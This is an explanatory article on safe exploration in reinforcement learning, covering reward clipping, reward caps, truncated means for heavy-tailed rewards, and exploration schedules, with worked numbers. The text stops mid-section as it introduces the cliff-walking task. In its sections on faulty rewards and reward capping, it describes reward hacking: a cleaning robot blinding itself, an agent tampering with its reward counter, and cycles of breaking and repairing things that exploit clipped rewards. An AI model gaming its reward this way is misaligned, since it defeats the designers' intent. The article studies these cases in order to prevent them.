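# Reward Clipping and Balanced Exploration as Safe-Exploration Techniques in Reinforcement Learning

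## What safe exploration means in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. The agent isn't shown the right answer, so it has to discover what works, and some of its attempts will fail. A failure in a video game loses points, but a failure on a real machine can destroy the machine. Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions in order to learn, without causing unacceptable harm in the process. Two common techniques are relevant to safe exploration. Reward clipping limits the size of the rewards the agent learns from, and balanced exploration adjusts how often, and in what direction, the agent departs from actions that already seem to work.

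### The learning loop

Suppose a small robot helicopter has to learn to hover. At each moment, its sensors measure its state, which consists of its position, speed and tilt. The agent then chooses an action, here a setting of the rotor controls. The helicopter moves, which produces a new state and a reward, perhaps +1 for staying near the target point and a negative number for drifting off, and the loop repeats. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so that the helicopter collects more reward.

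The agent tries to maximize reward over the whole flight. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives this quantity, called the return, as the sum R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards matter. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 percent as much as the same reward now. The agent cannot see its future rewards, so it relies on value estimates, which are guesses at the return that will follow from a given state or from a given action in that state, and it corrects some of them with every flight.

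An agent learning to fly a helicopter corrects its value estimates only for the actions it tries. Suppose it estimates the value of a gentle correction to the left at 40. It tried a sharper correction once, in a gust of wind, and estimates its value at 25. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will never try the sharp correction again, and it will never learn that this correction is worth 60 in still air. So the agent must sometimes take an action that does not look best.

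In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) identify safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They point out that exploration is dangerous because the agent takes actions whose consequences it does not understand well. Common methods either pick some actions at random, as epsilon-greedy does, or treat untried actions as promising, and neither tries to avoid harm. Cleverer methods could be worse, because an agent that follows one exploratory plan over many steps may get into more trouble than one that occasionally acts at random.

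A little prior knowledge can often make exploration safer. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. Very little knowledge of tigers is needed to see which is safer. Engineers often supply such knowledge by hand. For example, they program a helicopter to override its policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when designers can list the few things that could go wrong. An agent that runs a power grid can fail in far more ways, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a rule for each.

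### Three problems that look alike

Safe exploration concerns only harm during training. An agent learning to fly a helicopter might crash forty of them before it learns to hover perfectly. That agent explored unsafely, even though its final policy is safe. Another agent might get through training without any damage but learn to keep the helicopter on the ground with the rotor off, because its designer rewarded low fuel use and forgot to reward flying. This second failure comes from the reward rather than from unsafe exploration.

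Amodei and colleagues use a fictional office-cleaning robot to distinguish a faulty reward from unsafe exploration. If the robot is rewarded for an office free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none. This is reward hacking, gaining high reward in a way the designer did not intend, and it would remain a problem even if the robot had nothing left to learn. In unsafe exploration, the robot might stick a wet mop into an electrical outlet because it is still experimenting with ways to mop. The designer may have penalized electrocution correctly, and a robot with accurate beliefs would never do it.

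Research papers also distinguish safety during training from the safety of the finished policy. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) requires every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims for safety throughout learning and still calls this a fundamental challenge. In the announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test tasks, the aim is a self-driving car that can learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

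Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommended three measures in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*: how well the final policy does the task, whether it respects the safety limits, and the cost rate, which is the average harm per step over all of training. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that many benchmark comparisons evaluate only the final policy, and that even the cost rate doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. They illustrate this with two paths past a forbidden zone that have similar total costs. On one, the agent spends eight steps in a row inside the zone; on the other, it never spends more than three in a row, and it learns more about where the edge lies. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps relative to the length of the attempt.

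Yang and colleagues accept that safe exploration is unnecessary when an agent can train in a faithful simulator, where it can restart after a crash. But they note that perfect simulators are rarely available for robots and road vehicles, and that a policy trained in simulation still faces uncertainty once it leaves the region where it is known to be safe. Avoiding exploration altogether doesn't solve the problem either. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that learns to fly a helicopter by starting from a competent pilot's behaviour and adding small random disturbances to it. Without those disturbances, the agent never crashes the helicopter but also never discovers a better way to fly it.

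### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe is harm that the agent cannot make up for later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for irreparable errors and gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards.

Whether a failure during exploration counts as unsafe depends more on whether the agent can recover from it than on how bad it looks. An agent that loses an Atari game loses a limited amount of score, and the next game starts from the same opening screen with every option still available. The lost game is even useful, since it corrects some of the agent's value estimates. A helicopter that crashes cannot repair itself, so no later action can make up for the hovering it has forfeited, and the crash may also damage property or hurt someone.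 A crash inside a simulator is recoverable, and so is an afternoon of terrible flying that runs down the battery, even if it scores worse than any Atari game.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning leaves catastrophe out by assumption. The assumption has a name, ergodicity: from any state the agent can eventually reach any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, put it informally as a world in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and complain that authors present it as a harmless technicality when most physical systems would break before the exploring was done. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the loop above, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.)

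The way learning algorithms are scored can also hide the problem. Theorists usually judge an algorithm by its regret, the total reward it loses during learning compared with the best policy. Some versions compare the two only from the states the agent itself has reached, so an agent that has wrecked a helicopter is compared with the best policy for a wrecked helicopter. Plaut and colleagues point out that once an agent is in a state with no exit, all actions are equally bad, so whatever it does counts as optimal.

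Adding up rewards is part of the difficulty, because enough good steps can outweigh a bad one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead multiply the payoffs from each round. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product is the chance of avoiding it altogether. For example, a helicopter with a 99 percent chance of surviving each flight has about a 5 percent chance of surviving 300 flights.

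### Stating safety formally

To build safety into an algorithm, researchers need to state it as an explicit condition, and they have not agreed on one. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists at least five types of definition, including obedience to human wishes. Research on exploration mostly uses three formulations.

One way to explore safely is to make very large negative rewards improbable. García and Fernández describe a version in which the return must reach some minimum α with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the small chance of failure the designer accepts. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2008 paper by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, gives a stricter version that calls a step fatal if its reward falls below a fixed threshold. It also calls a state supercritical if no policy starting from there can guarantee avoiding a fatal step.

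The simplified gas turbine that Hans and colleagues use as a test case shows why the extra term is needed. More fuel means more power, but above half throttle a damaging vibration, the "humming", grows at every step. A step is fatal if its reward falls below −1. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 6, their formulas give a reward of about 2.3. Whether the controller then raises, holds or lowers the fuel, the next reward is between −1.2 and −1.5, so the current reward doesn't show that the next step will be fatal. This definition also requires unclipped rewards. If the designer clipped them to the range from −1 to +1, no reward could fall below the threshold and no step would count as fatal.

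Another approach is to keep the agent in states from which it can still undo what it has done. In Moldovan and Abbeel's formulation, the designer picks a safety level δ, and the agent may use only exploration policies that let it return to its starting state with probability at least δ if it is recalled at an arbitrary moment. The agent must have a single return policy that meets this threshold given all its uncertainty, so it is not enough that some route back exists. For example, if two maps are equally likely, and the route back goes left on one and up on the other, the agent can be certain that a route exists and still not know which to take.

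Reversibility works as a safety criterion for a hovering helicopter but suits other tasks poorly. Ray and colleagues object that it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since a helicopter fighting a fire has to drop water that it cannot take back. They prefer to record harm as a cost, separate from the reward, and to set a limit on it, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process. The limit is usually on expected total cost, and Eckel and colleagues stress that this can treat rare severe harm the same as frequent mild harm. For example, one crash with a cost of 100 in a hundred flights has the same average cost as a scrape with a cost of 1 on every flight.

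### Changing the goal or changing the exploration

García and Fernández divide the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change only how it explores.

An example from earlier work shows how changing the goal can change which policy an agent picks. Apart from a small later reward that is the same for both, one policy earns 311 on average and another earns 310, so an agent that maximises the average picks the first. In the worst case, the first policy earns 44 and the second still earns 310, so an agent that maximises the worst case picks the second. Other methods in this branch subtract a risk penalty from the return or maximise the return subject to a constraint, which is why the branch includes the constrained Markov decision process.

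Methods in the branch that changes the exploration use outside knowledge or a measure of risk. The outside knowledge can be earlier data that gives the agent a starting point, demonstrations to learn from, or advice that a teacher gives when the agent asks or when the teacher sees fit. The risk measure makes the agent less likely to choose actions that look dangerous. García and Fernández concede that this branch overlaps with the one that changes the agent's goal, since an agent with a new goal will also explore differently.

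Reward clipping does not appear in García and Fernández's table of methods, but by their logic it belongs with the methods that change the agent's goal. It replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range, and the agent then maximises the sum of the altered rewards. Clipping can therefore shrink large penalties, whereas the worst-case methods in the same group make an agent weigh bad outcomes more heavily. Balanced exploration belongs with the methods that change how the agent explores, but García and Fernández describe most ordinary exploration methods as blind to the risk of actions, and an agent that makes fewer random moves still chooses them blindly. It becomes a safety method in their sense only when information about danger guides the choice of actions.

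Researchers have taken four main approaches to safer exploration. The first is to clip rewards, on the view that an agent learns more steadily and pursues fewer misleadingly large rewards when no single reward can dominate its estimates. The second is to adjust how much the agent explores and how optimistic it is about the unknown, which proponents see as the sources of danger. The third, more cautious approach starts the agent from a baseline policy, an existing way of acting that is acceptably safe, and lets it explore further only while it can return to safety or call on a mentor, a trusted human or policy that can act in its place. The fourth treats harm separately from reward and sets a limit on it that the agent may not exceed, however well it performs its task.

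## The case for clipping rewards

One badly wrong reward can keep an agent repeating a poor action long after the fault that caused it has passed. Reward clipping prevents this by limiting how far any single reward can move the agent's value estimates. Engineers adopted clipping to stop neural networks from learning erratically, though, and most of the evidence for it still concerns how well agents learn rather than safety.

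### How clipping works

For the usual range of −1 to +1, the formula for clipping a reward r is:

clip(r) = max(−1, min(1, r))

A reward of 0.4 stays at 0.4, a reward of 4 becomes 1, and a reward of −30 becomes −1.

The agent then uses the clipped reward to update its value estimates. In Q-learning, a common method, Q(s, a) is the agent's value estimate for action a in state s, and after each step the agent changes it by this rule:

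Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, "max" takes the highest estimated value among the actions available there, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose the current estimate is 2.5, the highest estimated value in the next state is 2, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1. A reward of 4 would make the bracket 4 + 1.98 − 2.5 = 3.48, and the estimate would rise to 2.848. With clipping, the reward counts as 1, so the bracket is 0.48 and the estimate rises only to 2.548. The estimate can still go well above 1, since clipping applies to each reward separately. With γ at 0.99, an agent that earned +1 at every step forever would have a return of 100.

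The protection against faulty rewards is easiest to see when the agent repeatedly faces the same choice and later states don't matter. Suppose one action usually gives a reward of 0.5, the other is worth 0.8, and the agent has estimated both correctly. The learning rate is again 0.1. While exploring, the agent tries the worse action, and a broken sensor reports a reward of 1,000. The estimate for that action jumps to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1,000 − 0.5) = 100.45.

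A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, now prefers the worse action. Each further try gives a reward of 0.5 and removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after n tries the estimate is too high by 99.95 × 0.9ⁿ. The agent switches back to the better action only when this error falls below 0.3, which takes 56 tries. With clipping, the faulty reward counts as 1, so the estimate rises only to 0.55 and the agent still prefers the better action.

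The agent lost only 16.8 in reward over those 56 repetitions. But if the worse action also had a 1 percent chance of wrecking a helicopter each time, 56 repetitions would have about a 43 percent chance of wrecking it.

A fault in the other direction has a longer-lasting effect. If the sensor wrongly reports −1,000 for the better action, the action's estimated value drops from 0.8 to −99.28. A greedy agent will never try that action again, so it can't correct the estimate. With clipping, the estimate falls only to 0.62, and the action still has the highest estimate. The main objection to clipping as a safety measure is that it shrinks a real penalty of −1,000 in the same way.

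### Other kinds of clipping

Reinforcement learning researchers also use the word "clipping" for several other techniques, which would handle the faulty reward differently. One of them clips the prediction error, the bracketed term in the update rule, which is the gap between what the agent expected and what it found. In the example, the error of 999.5 would become 1 and the estimate would rise to 0.6, almost the same result as with reward clipping. The results differ much more if the reward of 1,000 is real and arrives every time. An agent that clips its errors then adds 0.1 to its estimate on each try and gets close to 1,000 after about 10,000 tries, while one that clips its rewards never values the action above 1.

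Gradient clipping acts later than reward clipping. When a neural network produces the value estimates, the training program computes a gradient, which is a list of how much to change each weight. Gradient clipping scales down the whole list if the changes are too large overall. This makes the update smaller, but an outlier reward can still largely determine its direction.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, clips a ratio of probabilities. The ratio, ρ, is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With a typical margin of 0.2, PPO maximises the average of:

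min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

The advantage, A, measures how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. If the old policy took a successful action 20 percent of the time, PPO gains nothing by raising that above 24 percent before it collects new data. This margin limits the change in the policy but not the advantage, so an outlier reward can still produce a very large advantage. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* that none of PPO's standard clipping methods directly targets such outliers. These methods also have no effect on the first update from each new batch of data, when the old and new policies are still the same.

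### From Atari scores to current practice

Reward clipping became popular because of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013), which trained a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) on seven Atari games. The network learned from the screen image and the score. The researchers wanted to use the same network design and training settings for every game, but the games keep score on very different scales. A rally in Pong is worth one point, while other games award hundreds of points at a time.

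The scale of rewards matters because training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the value it should have given, which changes the weights in proportion to the error. If the estimate is off by half, the error is 0.5 for a reward of 1 and 250 for a reward of 500. A learning rate that suits a game with rewards of 1 would therefore change the weights far too much in a game with rewards of 500.

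Mnih and colleagues therefore set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left rewards of 0 unchanged. They did this to limit the scale of the error derivatives (the pushes just described) and to make it easier to use one learning rate for every game; they did not give safety as a reason. They changed the rewards only during training and tested the network on the unmodified games, where it beat earlier methods on six of the seven and a human expert on three.

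Their rule discards more information than the formula above because it keeps only the sign of the reward. In the two-action example, 0.5 and 0.8 would both become 1, and the agent could not learn which action was better. Mnih and colleagues warned that this could hurt performance because the agent cannot tell large rewards from small ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a change of objective, because the agent learns to maximise how often it scores rather than how much. It would prefer, for example, two prizes of 10 points to one of 500.

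Clipping had nonetheless become common in deep reinforcement learning software by the time Zhuang and Sui wrote *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021). Designers who want to keep the size of rewards can use alternatives such as PopArt, which rescales the values the network has to predict as learning proceeds. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, PopArt can handle rewards that differ by several orders of magnitude without clipping them.

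In 2026, researchers still clip rewards mainly to control their scale. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language-model agents on simulated shopping, household tasks and mathematics. The agents get a reward for individual steps as well as for the final result, and clipping keeps the step rewards comparable in size to the final one. The clip changes the reward on only 0.4 to 5.2 percent of turns.

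In robotics, many of the problems come from large penalties. Designers often penalise a robot for the square of its velocity to encourage smooth movement, so a joint that moves ten times as fast incurs a hundred times the penalty. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) trained simulated robots on seven tasks, including flying a quadcopter, and varied the weight of the velocity penalty. The robots learned every task without the penalty, and large penalties generally made them less successful. Zhang and colleagues think this sensitivity helps explain why reward clipping works in practice, but they recommend dropping the velocity term instead and rewarding the robot only for its position and orientation, using terms that cannot become extreme. The robot still needs to observe its velocity to brake. Both this work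 and the language-model experiments use research systems, so they are weak evidence about what the most capable agents do.

### Capping rewards to prevent reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues list a related technique, the reward cap, among ten preliminary ideas for preventing reward hacking. A cap limits only the top of the reward range. Their explicit safety argument is that it can deter strategies with a very small chance of an enormous payoff.

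Suppose a cleaning robot can earn a reward of 100 by cleaning an office properly. It can also tamper with the program that counts its reward. A successful attempt, which happens one time in a thousand, sets the reward to a million. Tampering therefore earns 1,000 on average, so a robot that maximises its average reward will try it. If the designer caps the total reward at 100, tampering earns 0.1 on average and the robot is better off cleaning.

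The cap would also help if the robot found the bug by accident while exploring, because one lucky success would raise its estimate much less, as in the faulty sensor example. But a cap does not make exploration itself safer, since the robot with the wet mop isn't seeking an unusually large reward. Amodei and colleagues do not list reward capping among their answers to unsafe exploration.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also raises two reservations about capping rewards to prevent reward hacking. The first is that some hacks earn only ordinary rewards. A cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing dirt gets the same reward as it would in a clean office, so any cap that blocked this reward would also block the reward for actually cleaning.

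The designer may also need to cap the total reward rather than the reward at each step. Suppose the robot can earn at most 1 per step but finds a bug that gives it 1 at every step. Over 10,000 steps it collects 10,000, and Amodei and colleagues note that an agent that has found an easy source of reward won't be inclined to stop. Capping the total at 100 would remove the incentive to keep exploiting the bug once the robot had earned 100, but it would also remove the incentive to keep cleaning.

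Clipping both ends of the range can even create a new way to exploit the reward. Suppose the robot's reward at each step is the change in how clean the office is. Knocking over a bucket gives −3, and mopping up gives +1 per step for three steps, so the robot gains nothing by making a mess. If the designer clips rewards to the range from −1 to +1, the spill gives −1 but the mopping still gives a total of +3, so the robot gains 2 every time it knocks over the bucket and mops up. A reward cap avoids this problem because it leaves the −3 penalty unchanged.

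The same issue arises with the language-model agents in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, which earn step rewards for changes in their progress. Without clipping, those rewards add up to the agent's final progress, no matter how often it breaks and repairs something. With clipping, they may not, so the paper tracks the excess reward and the number of break-and-repair cycles during training. It does not claim that clipping prevents agents from earning extra reward through these cycles.

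### Why extreme rewards mislead an agent

Extreme rewards can also mislead for statistical reasons, even when nothing is broken and nobody is cheating. Rewards are heavy-tailed if their extreme values are common enough to make plain averages unreliable. Zhuang and Sui give the prices of financial instruments and network routing times as examples. An agent that averages such rewards can badly misjudge an action because of one or two unusual results.

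Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, studied this problem in its simplest form, the multi-armed bandit. The agent chooses repeatedly among several actions, each of which pays rewards from its own unknown distribution, and its choices never affect what it can do later. Their simplest remedy is the truncated mean, which counts any reward beyond a threshold as zero and then takes the average:

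estimate = (1/n) × Σ Xₜ · 1{|Xₜ| ≤ Bₜ}, where Bₜ = (ut / log(1/δ))^(1/p)

X₁ to Xₙ are the rewards from one action, and the term in braces is 1 if the reward is within the threshold and 0 otherwise. The designer has to know an upper bound u on the average of |X|^p, for some p greater than 1 and at most 2. With p = 2, the rewards only need to have a finite variance. δ is the highest chance of a larger error that the designer will accept.

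Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truncated mean is too high by no more than:

4u^(1/p) × (log(1/δ) / n)^((p−1)/p)

The same limit applies to an estimate that is too low. The best possible guarantee for the plain average gets worse much faster as the designer asks for more certainty. If δ is one in 10,000 and there are 1,000 rewards with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the formula limits the error of the truncated mean to about 0.38. The corresponding limit for the plain average is about 5.5.

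Truncation biases the estimate, because some of the extreme rewards it discards are real. The proof also bounds this bias. Whenever |X| is larger than the threshold B, it is smaller than |X|^p / B^(p−1), so the discarded rewards contribute at most u / B^(p−1) to the average. The same bound appears in *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (2023). A higher threshold reduces the bias but lets in more noise. Noise matters less when the agent has more rewards to average, so the threshold Bₜ can safely rise as the data accumulate, and the bias shrinks towards zero.

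With a fixed clip, the bias never goes away. Suppose one action gives a reward of 100 once in every hundred tries and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1, while a second action always gives 0.5. An agent that clips rewards at 1 will value the first action at 0.01 and prefer the second, however much data it collects. For a truncated mean with p = 2, u = 100 and δ at one in 10,000, the threshold rises above 100 at the 922nd try. From then on the agent counts every reward of 100 in full, and the rewards it left out earlier have less and less effect on its estimate.

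Bubeck and colleagues use these estimates in an algorithm called Robust UCB, which adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the action with the highest total. If the rewards have finite variance, the algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the same rate that other algorithms achieve when rewards stay within a fixed range. Earlier work that applied the plain average to heavy-tailed rewards had obtained only regret that grew polynomially, which is much faster.

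The truncated mean requires the designer to know u in advance. Its threshold is also centred on zero, so adding the same constant to every reward can change which action the agent picks. Bubeck and colleagues offer the median of means as an alternative, which splits the rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. It does not depend on where zero lies, but it takes more memory and time to update.

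Later researchers improved on Robust UCB. *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2021) reports an algorithm that does better in numerical tests. *Bandit algorithms* (2020) uses truncation in a method meant for both ordinary and heavy-tailed rewards, since a designer can rarely be certain that no action has heavy-tailed rewards.

### Experiments with learning agents

The experiments on clipping and truncation in learning agents measure how much reward the agents collect. They don't count accidents or report the cost rate that Ray and colleagues recommend, so they can show that an agent learns better but not that it does less harm while learning.

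Zhuang and Sui extended truncation from bandits to problems in which actions affect later states. Their version of Q-learning sets a reward to zero if it exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. In the two-action example, the faulty reward of 1,000 would become 0, and the estimate would drop from 0.5 to 0.45. They prove limits on the regret of this method and a related one, but the proofs don't cover lasting harm because they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other or starts afresh after a fixed number of steps.

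They also built Heavy-DQN, a version for neural networks, and tested it on MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards, using a symmetric α-stable distribution with α = 1.1. This distribution is the ordinary bell curve at α = 2, and its tails get heavier as α falls. At α = 1.1, the noise has a mean but infinite variance.

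The agent in MountainCar rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so Heavy-DQN groups similar states and counts how often the agent has tried each action in each group. With the best setting that Zhuang and Sui found, the threshold is about 1.5 after 100 tries, 13 after 1,000 and 118 after 10,000. They compared Heavy-DQN with a DQN without clipping and a DQN with the best fixed clipping range they found, from −5 to +5, using the same 24 random seeds for each method. Heavy-DQN quickly came close to the best possible policy, while the other two got stuck on worse ones.

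This is good evidence that a rising threshold can work better than a fixed one when rewards are very noisy. But it comes from one simple task with artificial noise, and Zhuang and Sui tuned their threshold on that same task. They also note that fixed clipping is meant to stabilise neural network training, while truncation is meant to estimate heavy-tailed rewards accurately, and they leave open whether the two are connected. The rising threshold has a drawback for safety, because it is lowest when the agent has just begun to try an action. The agent would therefore ignore a severe penalty when it has the least data about the danger.

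Outliers can also come from the agent's own estimates. Garg and colleagues trained PPO agents on eight simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and found that extreme values of the advantage became more common as training went on. Nearly all of them were negative, meaning an action turned out far worse than the agent expected. Garg and colleagues attribute this partly to value estimates that were too high for those actions. Rewards that come from a model still in training can also be noisy. Li, Zhao and colleagues found in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that clipping such rewards makes learning steadier.

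Garg and colleagues then clipped only the negative advantages, with a separate threshold for each task, and the agents did better on five of the eight tasks. Garg and colleagues chose the thresholds to maximise performance and concede that tuning one for every task may not be practical. Their aim was to show that the outliers interfere with learning. In a further test, they removed PPO's usual clipping devices and instead used a robust method based on medians to combine the gradients. Performance came close to that of standard PPO on seven of the tasks.

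Clipping negative advantages makes sense in a simulator, where a fall does no damage and an extreme value mostly disrupts training. On a real robot, an outcome far worse than expected could be the agent's first evidence that an action is dangerous.

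## The case for adjusting how much an agent explores

Reward clipping changes what an agent learns from an accident but does not prevent the accident. Many accidents in training happen because the agent took a random or untested action, so an obvious remedy is to have it take fewer such actions or choose them more carefully. An agent that explores less has fewer accidents, but it also discovers fewer good actions, because the simplest controls on exploration don't distinguish dangerous actions from promising ones.

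### Exploring and exploiting

An agent exploits when it takes the action with the highest value estimate, and explores when it takes any other. The right balance depends partly on how long the agent has left to use what it learns. Suppose a robot has one action that reliably gives a reward of 1 per step, and an untried action that has a 10 percent chance of always giving 2 and a 90 percent chance of always giving nothing. Trying the second action once loses 1 if it gives nothing, but gains 1 on every remaining step, including the trial, if it gives 2. On average, the trial loses 0.4 with five steps left and gains about 99 with 1,000 steps left.

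Now suppose the untried action also has a 1 percent chance of wrecking the robot, which would end all its rewards. With 1,000 steps left, trying the action still gains about 89 units of reward on average, so an agent that explores only to maximise its reward should take the risk. This calculation counts a wrecked robot only as 1,000 units of lost reward, and leaves out the price of the robot and any injury to people nearby unless the designer has included them in the reward.

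### The usual controls

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest way to control exploration. The agent picks an action at random with probability epsilon (ε) and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With four actions and ε at 0.1, each action other than the highest-valued one has a 2.5 percent chance of being chosen. Experience doesn't lower that chance for dangerous actions, so an agent next to an edge will still step off 2.5 percent of the time, even after falling a hundred times.

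Designers usually lower ε during training, because exploration teaches the agent less once its estimates are good. Mnih and colleagues started their Atari agent at ε = 1, so every action was random. They lowered ε linearly to 0.1 over the first million frames of training and kept it there for the remaining 9 million.

Softmax exploration uses the value estimates to decide how often to try each action:

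P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

The sum runs over all the available actions, and τ is the temperature. The agent chooses almost evenly among its actions when the temperature is high, and nearly always takes the best one when it is low. For example, a robot at an edge might have three safe moves that each give a reward of 1, and a fourth that takes it over the edge for a reward of −100, after which someone puts it back. Once the robot has learned these values, softmax gives the fourth move a probability of less than one in 10⁴⁴ with τ = 1, but about 11 percent with τ = 100. So a softmax agent tries a dangerous action when the temperature is too high, or when it has not yet learned how bad the action is.

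Agents that adjust their policy directly, such as those trained with PPO, often explore with the help of an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

The policy's entropy, H, is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The designer adds β × H to the quantity the agent maximises, where β sets the strength of the bonus. When an action is very unlikely, making it slightly more likely raises the bonus by more than it lowers the expected reward. The best policy under the bonus therefore gives every action some chance, including a fatal one. For a single choice with no later consequences, that policy is exactly the softmax formula with τ = β.

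Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods don't choose at random. They give each action a bonus for being unfamiliar and take the action with the highest total:

Q(a) + c √(ln t / N(a))

Here t is the current step number, N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a, and c sets the size of the bonus. An action the agent has never tried ranks above all the others. The robot at the edge will therefore try all four moves in its first four steps, and it is certain to fall once. García and Fernández similarly note that R-max, a method that assigns the highest possible value to every unfamiliar state, may be unsafe on its own because it encourages the agent to enter unknown territory.

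In Thompson sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's value, draws one value at random from each, and takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose the robot is sure that a safe move is worth 1, and its belief about an untried move is a bell curve centred on 0. If the standard deviation is 1, the robot picks the untried move 16 percent of the time. If it is 10, the robot picks it 46 percent of the time. So the less the agent knows about a dangerous action, the more often it tries it. A designer who already knows that the move is bad can build that into the initial belief, and the agent may then never try it.

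Apart from epsilon-greedy, these methods rarely repeat a fatal move once the agent has learned its value. This protection depends on the size of the penalty, so reward clipping weakens it. If the designer clips the −100 penalty to −1, softmax with τ = 1 chooses the fatal move 4.3 percent of the time instead of practically never, and UCB with c = 2 repeats it on the 20th step. With the full penalty, UCB's exploration bonus would take more than e²⁵⁵⁰ steps to outweigh it.

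### Counting the accidents

For the robot at the edge, we can easily calculate how much decreasing ε over time helps. Suppose the robot is beside the drop at every step, is reset after each fall, and always makes a safe greedy choice. It then falls only when it acts at random and picks the one move of four that takes it over the edge, so its chance of falling at each step is ε/4. The expected number of falls is the sum of these chances over all steps.

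| ε at step t | Expected falls in 1,000 steps | Expected falls over unlimited time | Chance of no fall in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | no limit | about 1 in 100 billion |
| 1/t | 1.9 | no limit | 15% |
| 1/t² | 0.4 | 0.4 | 64% |

With ε at 1/t, the expected number of falls is a quarter of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows very slowly but without limit. It reaches 1.9 after 1,000 steps and 3.6 after a million. With ε at 1/t², the corresponding sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the expected number of falls stays at about 0.4 however long the robot runs. The last column matters most for a robot that nobody can put back after a fall. Even under the most cautious of these schedules, it has a 36 percent chance of being destroyed.

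Most of that risk comes at the start. Both decreasing schedules begin with ε = 1, so the robot has a 25 percent chance of falling on its first step, when it knows least about its surroundings. The Atari schedule would be far worse, because a robot that spent a million steps beside the drop while ε decreased from 1 to 0.1 would fall an average of 137,500 times. Such failures don't matter in an Atari game, where the agent can start again.

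Exploring less also makes the robot less likely to find better routes, because epsilon-greedy gives every move other than the favourite the same chance. Suppose one of the other safe moves leads to a much better route. With ε at 1/t², the robot picks that move at random only 0.4 times on average, and there is a 64 percent chance that it never does, just as with the fatal move. Starting with a lower ε would reduce falls and discoveries of better routes in the same proportion.

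The standard proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the agent never stops trying every action in every state. An exploration rate that decays as 1/t can meet this condition. One that decays as 1/t² cannot, and the agent may settle permanently on a worse policy. Theorists have proved more general results in which an agent that explores enough to guarantee finding the best policy eventually suffers a disaster.

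The count also depends on the greedy choice being safe. If the robot wrongly estimates that the fatal move is best, a low ε makes it step off the edge almost every time until it lowers that estimate.

### Learning to stay away from the edge

An agent that can move around can also avoid accidents while still taking random steps, by staying in places where those steps do no harm. Whether it learns to do this depends on how it updates its value estimates, as a small task called cliff walking shows.

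The task takes place on a grid four squares high and twelve squares wide. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each step gives a reward of −1, while stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting (γ = 1). The shortest route takes 13 steps and runs along the edge of the cliff.

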